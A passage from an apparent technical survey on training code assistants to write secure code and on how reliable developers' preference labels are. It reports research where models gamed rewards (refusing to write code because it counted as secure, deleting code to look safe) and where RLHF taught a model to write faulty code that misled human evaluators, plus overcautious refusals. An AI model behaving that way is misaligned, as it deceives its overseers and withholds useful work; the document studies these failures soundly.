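The method, called LPO, needs pairs of solutions that differ mainly in their security, and the team made its own. It collected 534 security issues from MITRE's website and the manuals of two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, and picked 75 Python libraries that are easy to use insecurely. It then gave GPT-4o combinations of an issue and a library and asked for a task, an insecure solution, a secure solution and the reasons for each.

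The analysers flagged 37.4% of the GPT-4o solutions that were meant to be secure, either because the original issue remained or because there was another one. The team showed GPT-4o the warnings and asked for one revision, which cut the share to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision cut it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated. The finished dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 examples and covers 431 CWE categories.

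Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to write its security reasoning before the secure code. For `find_user`, it would name CWE-89, describe what goes wrong when code joins a name to a command, explain the placeholder, and then write the function.

The second stage applies the new loss. A program compares the two answers token by token and marks those that differ. If $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the marked tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, the gap between the answers is

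$$G = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{i\in D_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{i\in D_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i})$$

where each token's probability depends on the request and all the text before it. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(G-\gamma)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{i\notin D_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i})$$

The first term trains the model toward a gap of more than $\gamma$. The second is ordinary supervised training on everything else in the chosen answer, including the reasoning. The team set $\beta$ to 10, $\gamma$ to 5.4 and $\alpha$ to 0.05.

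Suppose each answer has 50 tokens, of which six differ, and the model gives each differing token a probability of 0.5 in the secure version and 0.01 in the insecure one. The gap is then 4.7, which is short of 5.4. If the answers had 500 tokens and the same six differed, the gap would be only 0.5. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two versions apart long after the model clearly prefers the secure one, which is why it needs a second term to keep the rest of the code intact.

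The table shows the share of usable programs with at least one security issue on the Security Eval benchmark (lower is better), followed by the share of general coding problems solved on the first attempt on HumanEvalX (higher is better).

| Model | Before | Supervised | DPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 / 47.0 | 29.3 / 50.5 | 27.5 / 51.1 | 20.9 / 51.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 55.6 / 30.4 | 31.1 / 36.5 | 29.9 / 36.2 | 15.6 / 37.2 |
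| Mistral 7B | 54.6 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 37.1 | 27.8 / 36.7 | 14.7 / 28.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3 / 33.2 | 31.6 / 38.2 | 31.8 / 38.4 | 11.4 / 38.9 |

The supervised stage roughly halved the share of insecure code. DPO reduced it almost no further, and SimPO did no better than DPO, but LPO halved it again for three of the four models. LPO also weakened coding ability, though the loss varied by model. Mistral lost nearly all the coding ability it had gained in the supervised stage, and on a second coding benchmark all four models scored 0.3 to 3.5 points lower with LPO than with supervised training.

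Further tests on StarCoder2 show what each part of the method contributes. Without the second term of the loss, the share of insecure programs fell to 8.0%, but the model solved only 27.4% of the coding problems. Some of its output was incoherent or wouldn't parse, which analysers can wrongly classify as secure. Without the written reasoning, security hardly changed, but the share of problems solved fell to 18.8%. Security also stayed about the same when the team removed every training example whose chosen answer the analysers still flagged. Training on the unrevised data, in which 37.4% of the chosen answers were flagged, left 30.7% of programs insecure. The method seems to tolerate some wrong labels, but not as many as the unrevised data contained.

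These results are less certain than they look because the token comparison marks every difference as "security-relevant", even a renamed variable or a new comment. The team also used CodeQL and Bandit both to guide the revision of the training data and to evaluate the finished models, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding what these two programs flag. But when the team removed from the training data every kind of weakness that appears in two of the benchmarks, the share of insecure code on Security Eval rose only from 11.4% to 16.6%, so the model had learned more than a list of known cases.

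### How different the rejected code should be

DiSCo's pairs come from a model that wrote both halves. Another approach is to take good code and damage it, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, which raises the question of how much damage is useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, tested this on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on real contracts, and then applied DPO with the real contract as the chosen answer and a damaged copy as the rejected one. They made the damaged copies in three ways:

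- *Style only*: renamed variables, irrelevant comments and unused statements.
- *General logic*: flipped comparisons, changed arithmetic and swapped lines.
- *Security-related*: edits to checks, access rights, the handling of data or payments. One example deletes the line that lets only the owner withdraw the balance.

They scored the results by their similarity to the reference contract, giving more weight to the terms that matter in this language. Style-only changes moved the score by at most 0.005 in either direction. General logic errors lowered it slightly for all three models, and security-related edits raised it by 0.034 to 0.039.

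Light damage worked best. At the main setting, the program altered about a tenth of the places it could edit in a contract, and the best model, from the Qwen family, scored 0.707. When the program altered seven tenths, the model scored 0.652, below its 0.672 before DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that a heavily damaged contract no longer resembles anything a model would write and is trivial to tell apart from the original. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it makes sense, since an assistant gains little from learning to avoid code it would never write.

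The score compares text, and nobody compiled the generated contracts, ran them or tested their security. Some of the "security-related" edits, such as changing where the program stores an argument, may also be harmless. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of rejected code matters, but weaker evidence that these contracts are safer.

### Lost functions and needless caution

Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, get both the insecure and the secure code in each pair from the model they are training. They write requests likely to lead to a particular weakness, use an analyser to find the insecure answers, and ask the same model to repair them. This avoids the shortage of real examples. An earlier project, SafeCoder, found only 465 usable fixes in 145 million changes to public code, perhaps because programmers remove most insecure code before sharing their changes.

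Training only on such pairs makes a model overcautious. If a function that cleans up text for a web page appears only in the secure answers, the model may start to use it everywhere, even when printing to a terminal. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs that, for an ordinary request, mark the ordinary code as chosen and the security-hardened code as rejected, even though the same hardened code can be the chosen answer to another request.

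These extra pairs were essential to keeping the generated code functional. With only a tenth of them, a small Phi-3 model wrote insecure code 5.9% of the time, but its score for working code fell from 42.8% to 15.3%. With seven tenths, it wrote insecure code 25.6% of the time and scored 45.1% for working code, so a comparison based on security alone would make the first model look far better.

ProSec used SimPO and still made models much safer. In the main test, the share of CodeLlama's code that was insecure fell from 52.0% to 26.0%. Ordinary methods can therefore work with near-identical pairs. On DiSCo, DPO and SimPO followed supervised training on the same secure answers, so the models may have had little left to learn.

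PurpCode uses reinforcement learning instead of pairs. After a supervised stage that teaches security rules, the model writes new answers, and CodeGuru, tests and model judges determine the reward. At first the model learned to answer without code, which always counted as secure. The team then gave the full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal. On these tasks, an attempt has a higher expected reward than a refusal only if it has more than an 80% chance of being secure. The rest of the training, which rewarded working code and helpful answers to harmless questions about security, seems to have kept the model from refusing too often.

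Liu and colleagues compared the methods on one model with 14 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Code that works and is secure (CWEval) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| General coding problems solved | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

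SafeCoder scores very well in the first row and very badly in the others. PurpCode does well throughout, and its 98.4% comes from CodeQL, a different analyser from the one that set its reward. But on the only measure that requires code to both work and be secure, it scored just four points higher than the original model, a difference of one task out of the 25 in that part of CWEval.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, report that earlier methods often lowered a combined score for security and function by 14% to 54%. They consider analysers unsuitable as a reward because analysers cover too few weaknesses, often need code that compiles, and are slow. The speed problem looks solvable, since the PurpCode team used CodeGuru to check thousands of snippets in under a minute by submitting them together.

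Wu and colleagues instead trained a reward model to detect insecure code, and say that their method raised the combined score by about 10%. On PrimeVul, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable functions, but half of its warnings were about functions labelled safe, even though it was told which kind of weakness to look for. They also reward answers that are similar in length and structure to the original model's, so that the assistant doesn't delete code to look safe. This prevents empty programs but doesn't check that the code works.

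### When insecure code is the desired answer

All these methods depend on which code is labeled secure and which insecure. If someone swaps these two columns in DiSCo, the same training produces an assistant that prefers insecure code, and the DiSCo paper warns that others could do this deliberately.

The harm may spread well beyond code. Betley and co-authors found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code as the desired answer, with no warning to the user, also misbehaved on topics unrelated to programming, for instance by giving harmful advice. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, this wider misbehaviour didn't appear. The finding is a strong reason to check before training that insecure code is marked as the *rejected* answer, but it is not an argument against using it that way. For `find_user`, running the O'Brien test on both answers would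 be enough, since the rejected one should fail and the chosen one should pass.

Developers can also ask for insecure code. Someone testing a program on their own machine may turn off certificate checks, which confirm that the program is connected to the right server, because the checks get in the way. If an assistant remembers this as a preference, it may leave the checks off in a later project where they matter. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok by storing requests of the form "Please remember that I prefer [insecure practice] for ease of debugging". In a later session, they gave the assistant a task where that practice would do harm.

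The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. Each stored preference matched the weakness that the next task could expose, so these are bad cases, not typical ones. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers to the Python tasks, and Gemini in only 10.3%. ChatGPT warned about 67.4% of its vulnerable answers when the same preference appeared in the request itself, compared with 27.6% when it came from memory.

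A stored preference affects one user, but if a company trains on accepted suggestions, the same choice becomes a chosen answer in the training data and can affect everyone. A developer's acceptance shows that the code suited them that day, so a project that wants secure code needs a separate security label. In Chen and colleagues' test, a filter on stored preferences caught every risky entry and returned the assistants to their usual behaviour. Adding security requirements to the request or to memory cut the share of vulnerable code by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but it also cut the share of working code by up to 15.9 points.

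## How accurate developers' choices are, and how far they agree

When two developers pick different answers to the same request, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. A developer who prefers the version of `find_user` that joins the name to the database command has probably overlooked the danger, and would choose the other version after seeing the function fail on the name O'Brien. A developer who prefers code without comments may not have overlooked anything. Both choices look the same in a preference dataset, but a company should overrule the first and has no good reason to overrule the second.

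If a program can check which answer is better, researchers can measure how often developers choose it. Otherwise, they can only measure how often developers agree with each other.

### Correctness, speed and security

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with CodePrefBench, a benchmark they built for *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. It includes 1,219 pairs in which one answer is better by a checkable standard:

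- *Correctness* (660 pairs): a solution written by a person, and a model's solution that fails its tests.
- *Efficiency* (352 pairs): two correct solutions, one of which needs fewer processor instructions.
- *Security* (207 pairs): code that a static analyser flagged, and GPT-4o's repair, which the analyser accepts.

Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Two-thirds had degrees in computer science, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each judgment took an average of 7.8 minutes, so each pair took 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage. At $60 an hour, the median rate in the December 2026 job listings, each pair would cost $23.40.

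The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores count a verdict of "equal" as half right. Liu and colleagues also report how much of each score comes from such verdicts, which makes it possible to separate the missed differences from the wrong choices:

| Quality | Score | Chose the better code | Called them equal | Chose the worse code | Right when they chose |
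|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

Developers were right in about 47 of the 54 pairs where they chose a side on security. Their score looks barely better than guessing because they saw no difference in the other 153. For example, both versions of `find_user` return the right user for "Smith", so someone who isn't thinking about apostrophes sees them as equivalent. A few of the "equal" verdicts may have been reasonable, since an analyser decided which code counted as secure, and analysers raise false alarms.

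Efficiency had the fewest "equal" verdicts and by far the most wrong choices. In one pair out of five, the majority preferred the slower program. Speed is easy to misjudge from the source code. For example, `if name in names` looks the same whether `names` is a list or a set, but Python searches a list item by item, while it finds an entry in a set almost immediately.

A wrong choice harms training more than a missed difference. If developers call two answers equal, the project has paid for a judgment that yields no preference pair, but if they choose the slower program, it gets a pair with the chosen and rejected answers reversed. With ties dropped, about 7% of correctness labels, 13% of security labels and 22% of efficiency labels would be wrong. Efficiency labels are therefore the noisiest, although security has the lowest score.

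Asking developers how confident they are would catch only some of these problems. No one reported low confidence in any category. Developers reported "very high" confidence in 31.8% of judgments on correctness, 19.2% on security and 11.3% on efficiency, the same order as their accuracy when they chose a side. But they were confident about security while missing most of the flaws, as one would expect if they didn't know the flaws were there.

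Majority voting may have made the security result worse. Suppose each developer has a two-in-three chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three miss it is

$$3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{20}{27} \approx 74\%$$

which is almost exactly the share of pairs that developers called equal. All three would miss it only 30% of the time. Real developers share blind spots, so the true gap between these two figures is probably smaller. Still, a project that wants security labels should look again at any pair in which even one developer sees a flaw, and let a test or a specialist settle it. Filters that discard the most unusual rating, like the one NVIDIA used, do the opposite.

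### Programs trained to pass a quick check

Developers' accuracy also depends on how the model was trained, because training can make faults in its code harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes solutions to programming-contest problems.

One research team didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so it simulated a hurried evaluator. In a pilot study, its human evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and tried only simple inputs. The team therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, out of an average of 34, and 0 otherwise.

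Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The team had hired 20 people and removed those who were careless or handed in answers that looked like ChatGPT's.

The training hardly changed how many programs were correct, but the share that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and nine of the ten students made more mistakes. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of faulty programs that students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students put in at least as much effort on the programs from after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing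 slightly more tests.

One student ran four tests, saw the program pass them all and declared it certainly correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. If the four tests had been a random sample of the full set, the program would have passed all four about 0.5% of the time ($0.268^4$). The tests that people write in a hurry are easier than a random sample, and the model had learned to pass easy tests. The model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students found them harder to read and relied more on their tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

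The team also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only when its program passed every test. More of its programs were correct, and its faulty programs misled the students much less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training setup (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The worst affect the original paper's other experiment, in which a model answers questions about long stories. The training program cut the stories so short that most of the questions became unanswerable. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

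The programming experiment has milder versions of these faults. The training program truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code. The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. The team replied that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

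The direction of the programming result still seems credible, because the version trained on every test presumably had the same length limits, yet it misled people much less. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from ten students and a flawed training run.

The result matters most for feedback that people give quickly. The students took about nine minutes per program, while developers in Copilot Arena typically accepted a suggestion within 6 to 9 seconds. Training a model on such acceptances similarly rewards code that looks right at a glance. The result also means that a project can't measure its annotators' accuracy once and rely on that figure for later versions of the model. It should keep mixing programs with known faults into the model's newest answers.

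Payment can distort labels too. Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, the amounts were $4 and $2. A student with probability $p$ of being right therefore earned an average of $8p + 1$ dollars by claiming certainty and $2p + 2$ by claiming 75%. Claiming certainty paid more on average whenever $p$ was above one in six, so even students who were guessing had reason to claim it. The team wanted to discourage students from answering "unsure" and warned against reading the confidence ratings as real probabilities.

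When the team later compared the students' verdicts with the two-test reward, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the reward, 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with true correctness. The students agreed with each other more closely than with the facts, probably because they took the same shortcuts. High agreement between annotators can therefore mean that they all missed the same fault.

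### Two experts and one matter of taste

For *Subjective Code Preferences*, Mokhova and colleagues tried to remove correctness from the comparison altogether. In each of their 2,944 pairs of Python snippets, both snippets solve the same problem, and they differ mainly in one of four qualities:

- the amount of commenting
- modularity, meaning how far the code is split into small functions
- complexity, meaning how fast the time and memory it needs grow with the size of the input
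- readability.

A note on the screen described how the two snippets differed, for example that one used minimal comments and the other extensive ones. Three of the project's 73 experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). The scale has no midpoint because people tend to choose a neutral option when they have one.

The team measured disagreement by the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair. In one pair, both snippets compute Fibonacci numbers, one with a single comment and the other with a comment on nearly every step. The three experts rated this pair 5, 1 and 1, so the gaps are 4, 4 and 0, and the average is 2.67. Across all pairs, the average was 1.74. It was highest for commenting (1.93), followed by modularity (1.81), complexity (1.67) and readability (1.49).

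Random ratings would give 1.94 if people used each of the six points equally often. Of the 36 possible combinations of two ratings, 6 have no gap, 10 have a gap of 1, 8 a gap of 2, and so on:

$$\frac{10\cdot 1 + 8\cdot 2 + 6\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 5}{36} = \frac{70}{36} \approx 1.94$$

The experts' average gap of 1.74 is close to what we would expect if they chose at random among all six points. This comparison is only a rough guide, because real experts don't use all six points equally often. Two people choosing at random among the middle four points would differ by 1.25 on average, and two choosing at random between the two extremes would differ by 2.5. So 1.74 could be better or worse than chance, depending on how the experts spread their ratings. Shuffling the experts' actual ratings among the pairs and measuring the gap again would give a fairer baseline.

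The average gap also mixes the direction of a preference with its strength. Ratings of 2 and 3 are only one point apart but favour different snippets, so they would produce opposite training labels, while ratings of 3 and 5 are two points apart but favour the same snippet. Anyone training on this data would also need to know how often two experts favoured the same snippet.

Mokhova and colleagues avoided the usual measures of inter-annotator agreement because they consider these preferences subjective and didn't want to imply that each pair has a correct answer. That concern is reasonable when choosing a "gold" label, but kappa, one of the usual measures, compares annotators only with each other and doesn't require a correct answer. Reporting it would have made the results easier to compare with those of other projects.

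Two features of the project probably add to the disagreement. The experts worked fast, at about 90 pairs an hour in the pilot study, or 40 seconds per pair. Also, a language model wrote the heavily commented versions, and in the Fibonacci example many of its comments just repeat the code, such as one explaining that the function returns 0 if `n` is 1. An expert who likes comments in general may have rejected code with comments like these.

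When experts had only a slight preference, the team asked some of them for reasons. In one pair, both programs find the longest sequence of letters common to two strings. One is simple, but its running time grows exponentially, and the other stores intermediate results and is much faster. The ratings were 2, 3 and 5, where 5 strongly favours the faster program. The experts who gave the 2 and the 3 weighed speed and comments differently. The first argued that a working algorithm is acceptable as long as it has proper comments. The second objected to the slow program's running time, but complained that the fast one lacked comments.

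### A second opinion on 470 votes

*BigCodeArena* checked its votes by having two experts judge 470 conversations drawn at random from the 4,731 in its main analysis. Each expert had more than five years of experience in the relevant languages. The experts didn't see the original votes, and they had to run every program, try it out carefully and vote within ten minutes.

One expert agreed with the original votes in 80.4% of cases (kappa 0.61) and the other in 86.0% (kappa 0.72). The experts agreed with each other in 83.2% of cases (kappa 0.67). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance.

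The two experts agreed with the original voters 83.2% of the time on average, as often as they agreed with each other. Their extra care and experience therefore didn't set them apart from the original voters. But this doesn't show that anonymous visitors judge as well as experts, because some of the original votes came from a group of 15 experienced volunteers whom the project had recruited and given detailed guidelines.

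The sample may also have contained mostly clear-cut cases. The three kappas imply that chance agreement was about 50% each time, as it would be if two people chose evenly between two options. Frequent votes for a tie or "both bad" would have lowered that figure, so ties were probably rare in the sample or left out of the calculation.

### Why the figures differ

The BigCodeArena experts look far more consistent than the participants in Mokhova and colleagues' study, but they were not necessarily better judges, because agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as the people comparing them. The programs in BigCodeArena can differ in any respect, including whether they work at all. If one photo gallery shows a neat grid and the other a blank page, almost everyone will make the same choice. Mokhova and colleagues built their pairs so that neither snippet was simply wrong, which removed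 the cases that people find easiest to agree on.

Measured agreement also depends on the rating scale. Two experts who prefer the same program agree when there are only two options, but they can be two points apart on a six-point scale if one feels more strongly. A six-point scale also has no midpoint, so experts with no preference must still pick a side, and some of the differences between ratings reflect indifference.

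Leaving out ties and disputed pairs raises agreement. The fourth part of CodePrefBench covers general preferences, which no program can check. To build it, Liu and colleagues generated eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks and showed three developers the two that differed most. They left out ties and pairs on which the developers' preferences conflicted. Only 145 pairs remained, fewer than half, even though the team had chosen solutions that differed. The developers agree on all the remaining pairs because the team selected those pairs for agreement. The kappa of 0.897 for HelpSteer3-Preference is high partly for the same reason.

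Running the code gives experts the same evidence, so two who both watch a game freeze don't have to guess whether it works. They may still try different things. BigCodeArena attributes most of the remaining disagreement to programs that both run but differ in how they handle inputs, error messages or the user's next step. For example, one expert may enter an invalid date and see a crash, while the other enters a valid one and notices only the layout.

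Finally, people fill in missing context in different ways. In one of Mokhova and colleagues' pairs, both versions find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The less efficient version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other uses division. Two experts preferred the less efficient version. The third slightly preferred the other because the subtracting version would call itself too many times on large inputs. It needs only two subtractions for 12 and 18 but about a million for 1,000,000 and 1, and Python by default stops a function that calls itself more than about 1,000 levels deep. The request didn't include the expected size of the numbers, so someone thinking of typical inputs and someone thinking of the worst case can choose differently and both be right about the code.

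### Telling a mistake from a difference of taste

An agreement figure alone can't show whether people made mistakes or wanted different things. The 83.2% agreement between the BigCodeArena experts fits at least two explanations. Suppose every pair has one better program, and each expert independently finds it with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.832$$

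This gives an $a$ of about 0.91, so each expert would be wrong about one pair in eleven. Another possibility is that the experts make no mistakes, but everyone prefers the same program in only two-thirds of the pairs and tastes are evenly split in the rest. The experts would then agree in $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$ of the pairs, or 83.3%. More time and better tests would raise agreement if the disagreements come from mistakes, but not if they come from differences in taste. Both probably contribute.

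A project can check whether a developer made a mistake by showing them a fact they may have missed. If a developer called the two versions of `find_user` equally secure, the project can show them the O'Brien test and ask again. If they change their answer, the first one was a mistake. But the project has no comparable fact to show an expert who prefers the Fibonacci function with few comments.

Asking developers the same question twice also helps separate differences in taste from indifference. Two developers who disagree and give the same answers a week later probably have different tastes. If each of them switches at random, they probably don't care much, and the project should record a tie. In the small retest of chat answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their judgments so often that indifference may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

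How a project should combine votes depends on whether annotators disagree because some are mistaken or because their preferences differ. If annotators make independent mistakes and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. But if 60% of engineers like sparse comments and 40% like detailed ones, adding annotators only makes the label more likely to favour sparse comments. The minority's preference is still valid, and an assistant trained on the majority label will serve those engineers worse. For such pairs, it is better to keep the individual votes and record who cast them and for what kind of project.

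Some pairs involve both a difference in taste and an error. The two Fibonacci functions differ mainly in their comments, but they share a bug. If `n` is 0, each function calls itself with −1 and −2, prints "Incorrect input" twice and then crashes. The experts' ratings of 5, 1 and 1 reflect a real difference in taste, but training on either program as the chosen answer would make the bug more likely. A project should therefore test both programs before asking anyone which they prefer.

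Many disputes would disappear if requests were more specific. If the request for a common divisor specifies numbers up to a billion, the subtracting version is wrong, and a test can show it. If it specifies a classroom exercise with numbers below 100, both versions work, and an expert can choose the one that is easier to explain.

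## Training on noisy preference labels

When a developer overlooks an SQL injection vulnerability and picks the insecure version of `find_user`, training makes the model more likely to produce that version, just as it would if the label were right. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the mistakes are random or concentrated in one kind of code.

### What random flips do to the scores

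The simplest model of label noise gives every label the same probability $\varepsilon$ of naming the wrong answer. If answer A's true score exceeds B's by $s$, the dataset shows A as the chosen answer with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(s) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-s)$$

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of $s$:

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
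|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

The better answer keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But wrong labels shrink the gaps between scores, and large gaps shrink most, because the learned gap can never exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When 20% are wrong, this limit is 1.39, and the model scores serious and moderate faults almost the same.

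Noise also increases the number of labels needed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan show in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that, for a simplified class of models, their noise-corrected method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

Estimates of the noise in real preference labels differ. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most datasets. In Liu and colleagues' test, the share of labels that developers got wrong ranged from about 7% for correctness to 22% for efficiency.

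### Voting and weighting raters

If three raters make independent mistakes and each is right with probability $a$, their majority vote is right with probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but from 60% to only about 65%, and it lowers accuracy when $a$ is below 50%.

Three labels may be more useful on three different pairs than in a majority vote on one. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, a label with 20% noise is worth 0.36 of a clean one, so labels on three different pairs are worth 1.08 clean labels, compared with 0.63 for a majority of three on one pair. If mistakes are random and new pairs cost little, a project should label more pairs instead of labelling each one three times. The best reason to have several people label the same pair is that their disagreements show which pairs need another look.

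Now suppose that each developer is again right on 80% of pairs, but they all make mistakes on the same pairs. One pair in five contains a vulnerability that nobody notices, and everyone prefers the insecure version because it is shorter. A majority vote is still right on only 80% of pairs, whether three developers vote or a hundred. Every label on the vulnerable pairs is wrong, so the model learns to prefer the insecure code. Adding votes can't correct these labels, but running `find_user` on the name O'Brien can reveal the vulnerability.

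Projects that want to trust some raters more than others can use the standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts from the majority vote on each item and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they match it. It then recalculates the labels, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With two options, a rater of accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. If two raters with 60% accuracy pick A and one with 90% accuracy picks B, a simple majority would pick A, but the total weights are 0.81 for A and 2.20 for B, so B is the better answer with a probability of 80%. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can also represent a rater who calls too many pairs equal.

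The method needs many items that several people have judged. Copilot Arena's votes don't qualify, because its users averaged seven votes each, on their own code. The method also gives the wrong weights when most annotators share a blind spot. If only a security specialist notices vulnerabilities, the specialist keeps disagreeing with the consensus and gets a low weight. A project can reduce this problem by including pairs for which a test has established the right answer, and by estimating each person's accuracy separately for security, speed and correctness. *RE-PO* also lists inconsistent instructions as a cause of noise, and weighting individuals can't correct for an instruction that misled all of them.

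### Two corrections to DPO

Let $h = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ be the assistant's current gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and let $L(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$ be DPO's loss for the pair. If the label were flipped, the loss would be $L(-h)$.

*Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two. This is a form of *label smoothing*, which treats a label as probably right instead of certain:

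$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) + \varepsilon\,L(-h)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues' *robust DPO* (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) - \varepsilon\,L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The formulas look similar, but conservative DPO penalises a wide gap $h$ and robust DPO rewards one. Since $L(-h) = L(h) + h$, the conservative loss equals $L(h) + \varepsilon h$ and the robust loss equals $L(h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}h$. Robust DPO never stops widening the gap, whereas conservative DPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 stops once the predicted preference reaches 0.9, which limits how closely the model can fit any one label.

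Rewarding a wide gap may seem reckless when labels are unreliable, but random flips shrink the gap, and the reward restores it. Suppose $h$ is the gap in favour of the truly better answer. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average of the two cases, the $L(-h)$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $L(h)$ is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$$

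The robust loss on noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones.

With unlimited data, a true gap of 3 and 20% of labels reversed, plain DPO learns a gap of 1.22 and robust DPO recovers the true gap. Conservative DPO learns a gap of only 0.68, because it further shrinks a gap that noise has already reduced. *PORT* (2026) states that conservative DPO has provable guarantees, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method's loss is still biased. Any benefit must come from preventing the model from memorising individual wrong labels in a limited dataset.

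That benefit is inconsistent in their experiments, which used text instead of code. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed, and scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

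#### Guessing the noise rate

Both methods need a value for $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows in real data. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that works best on held-out pairs, though the labels of those pairs also contain mistakes.

With robust DPO, underestimating the noise rate is safer than overestimating it. In the example with a true gap of 3 and 20% noise, assuming 10% gives a gap of 1.65, which is still better than no correction. Assuming 23% or more leaves no finite best gap, so training would keep widening the gap until something else stopped it.

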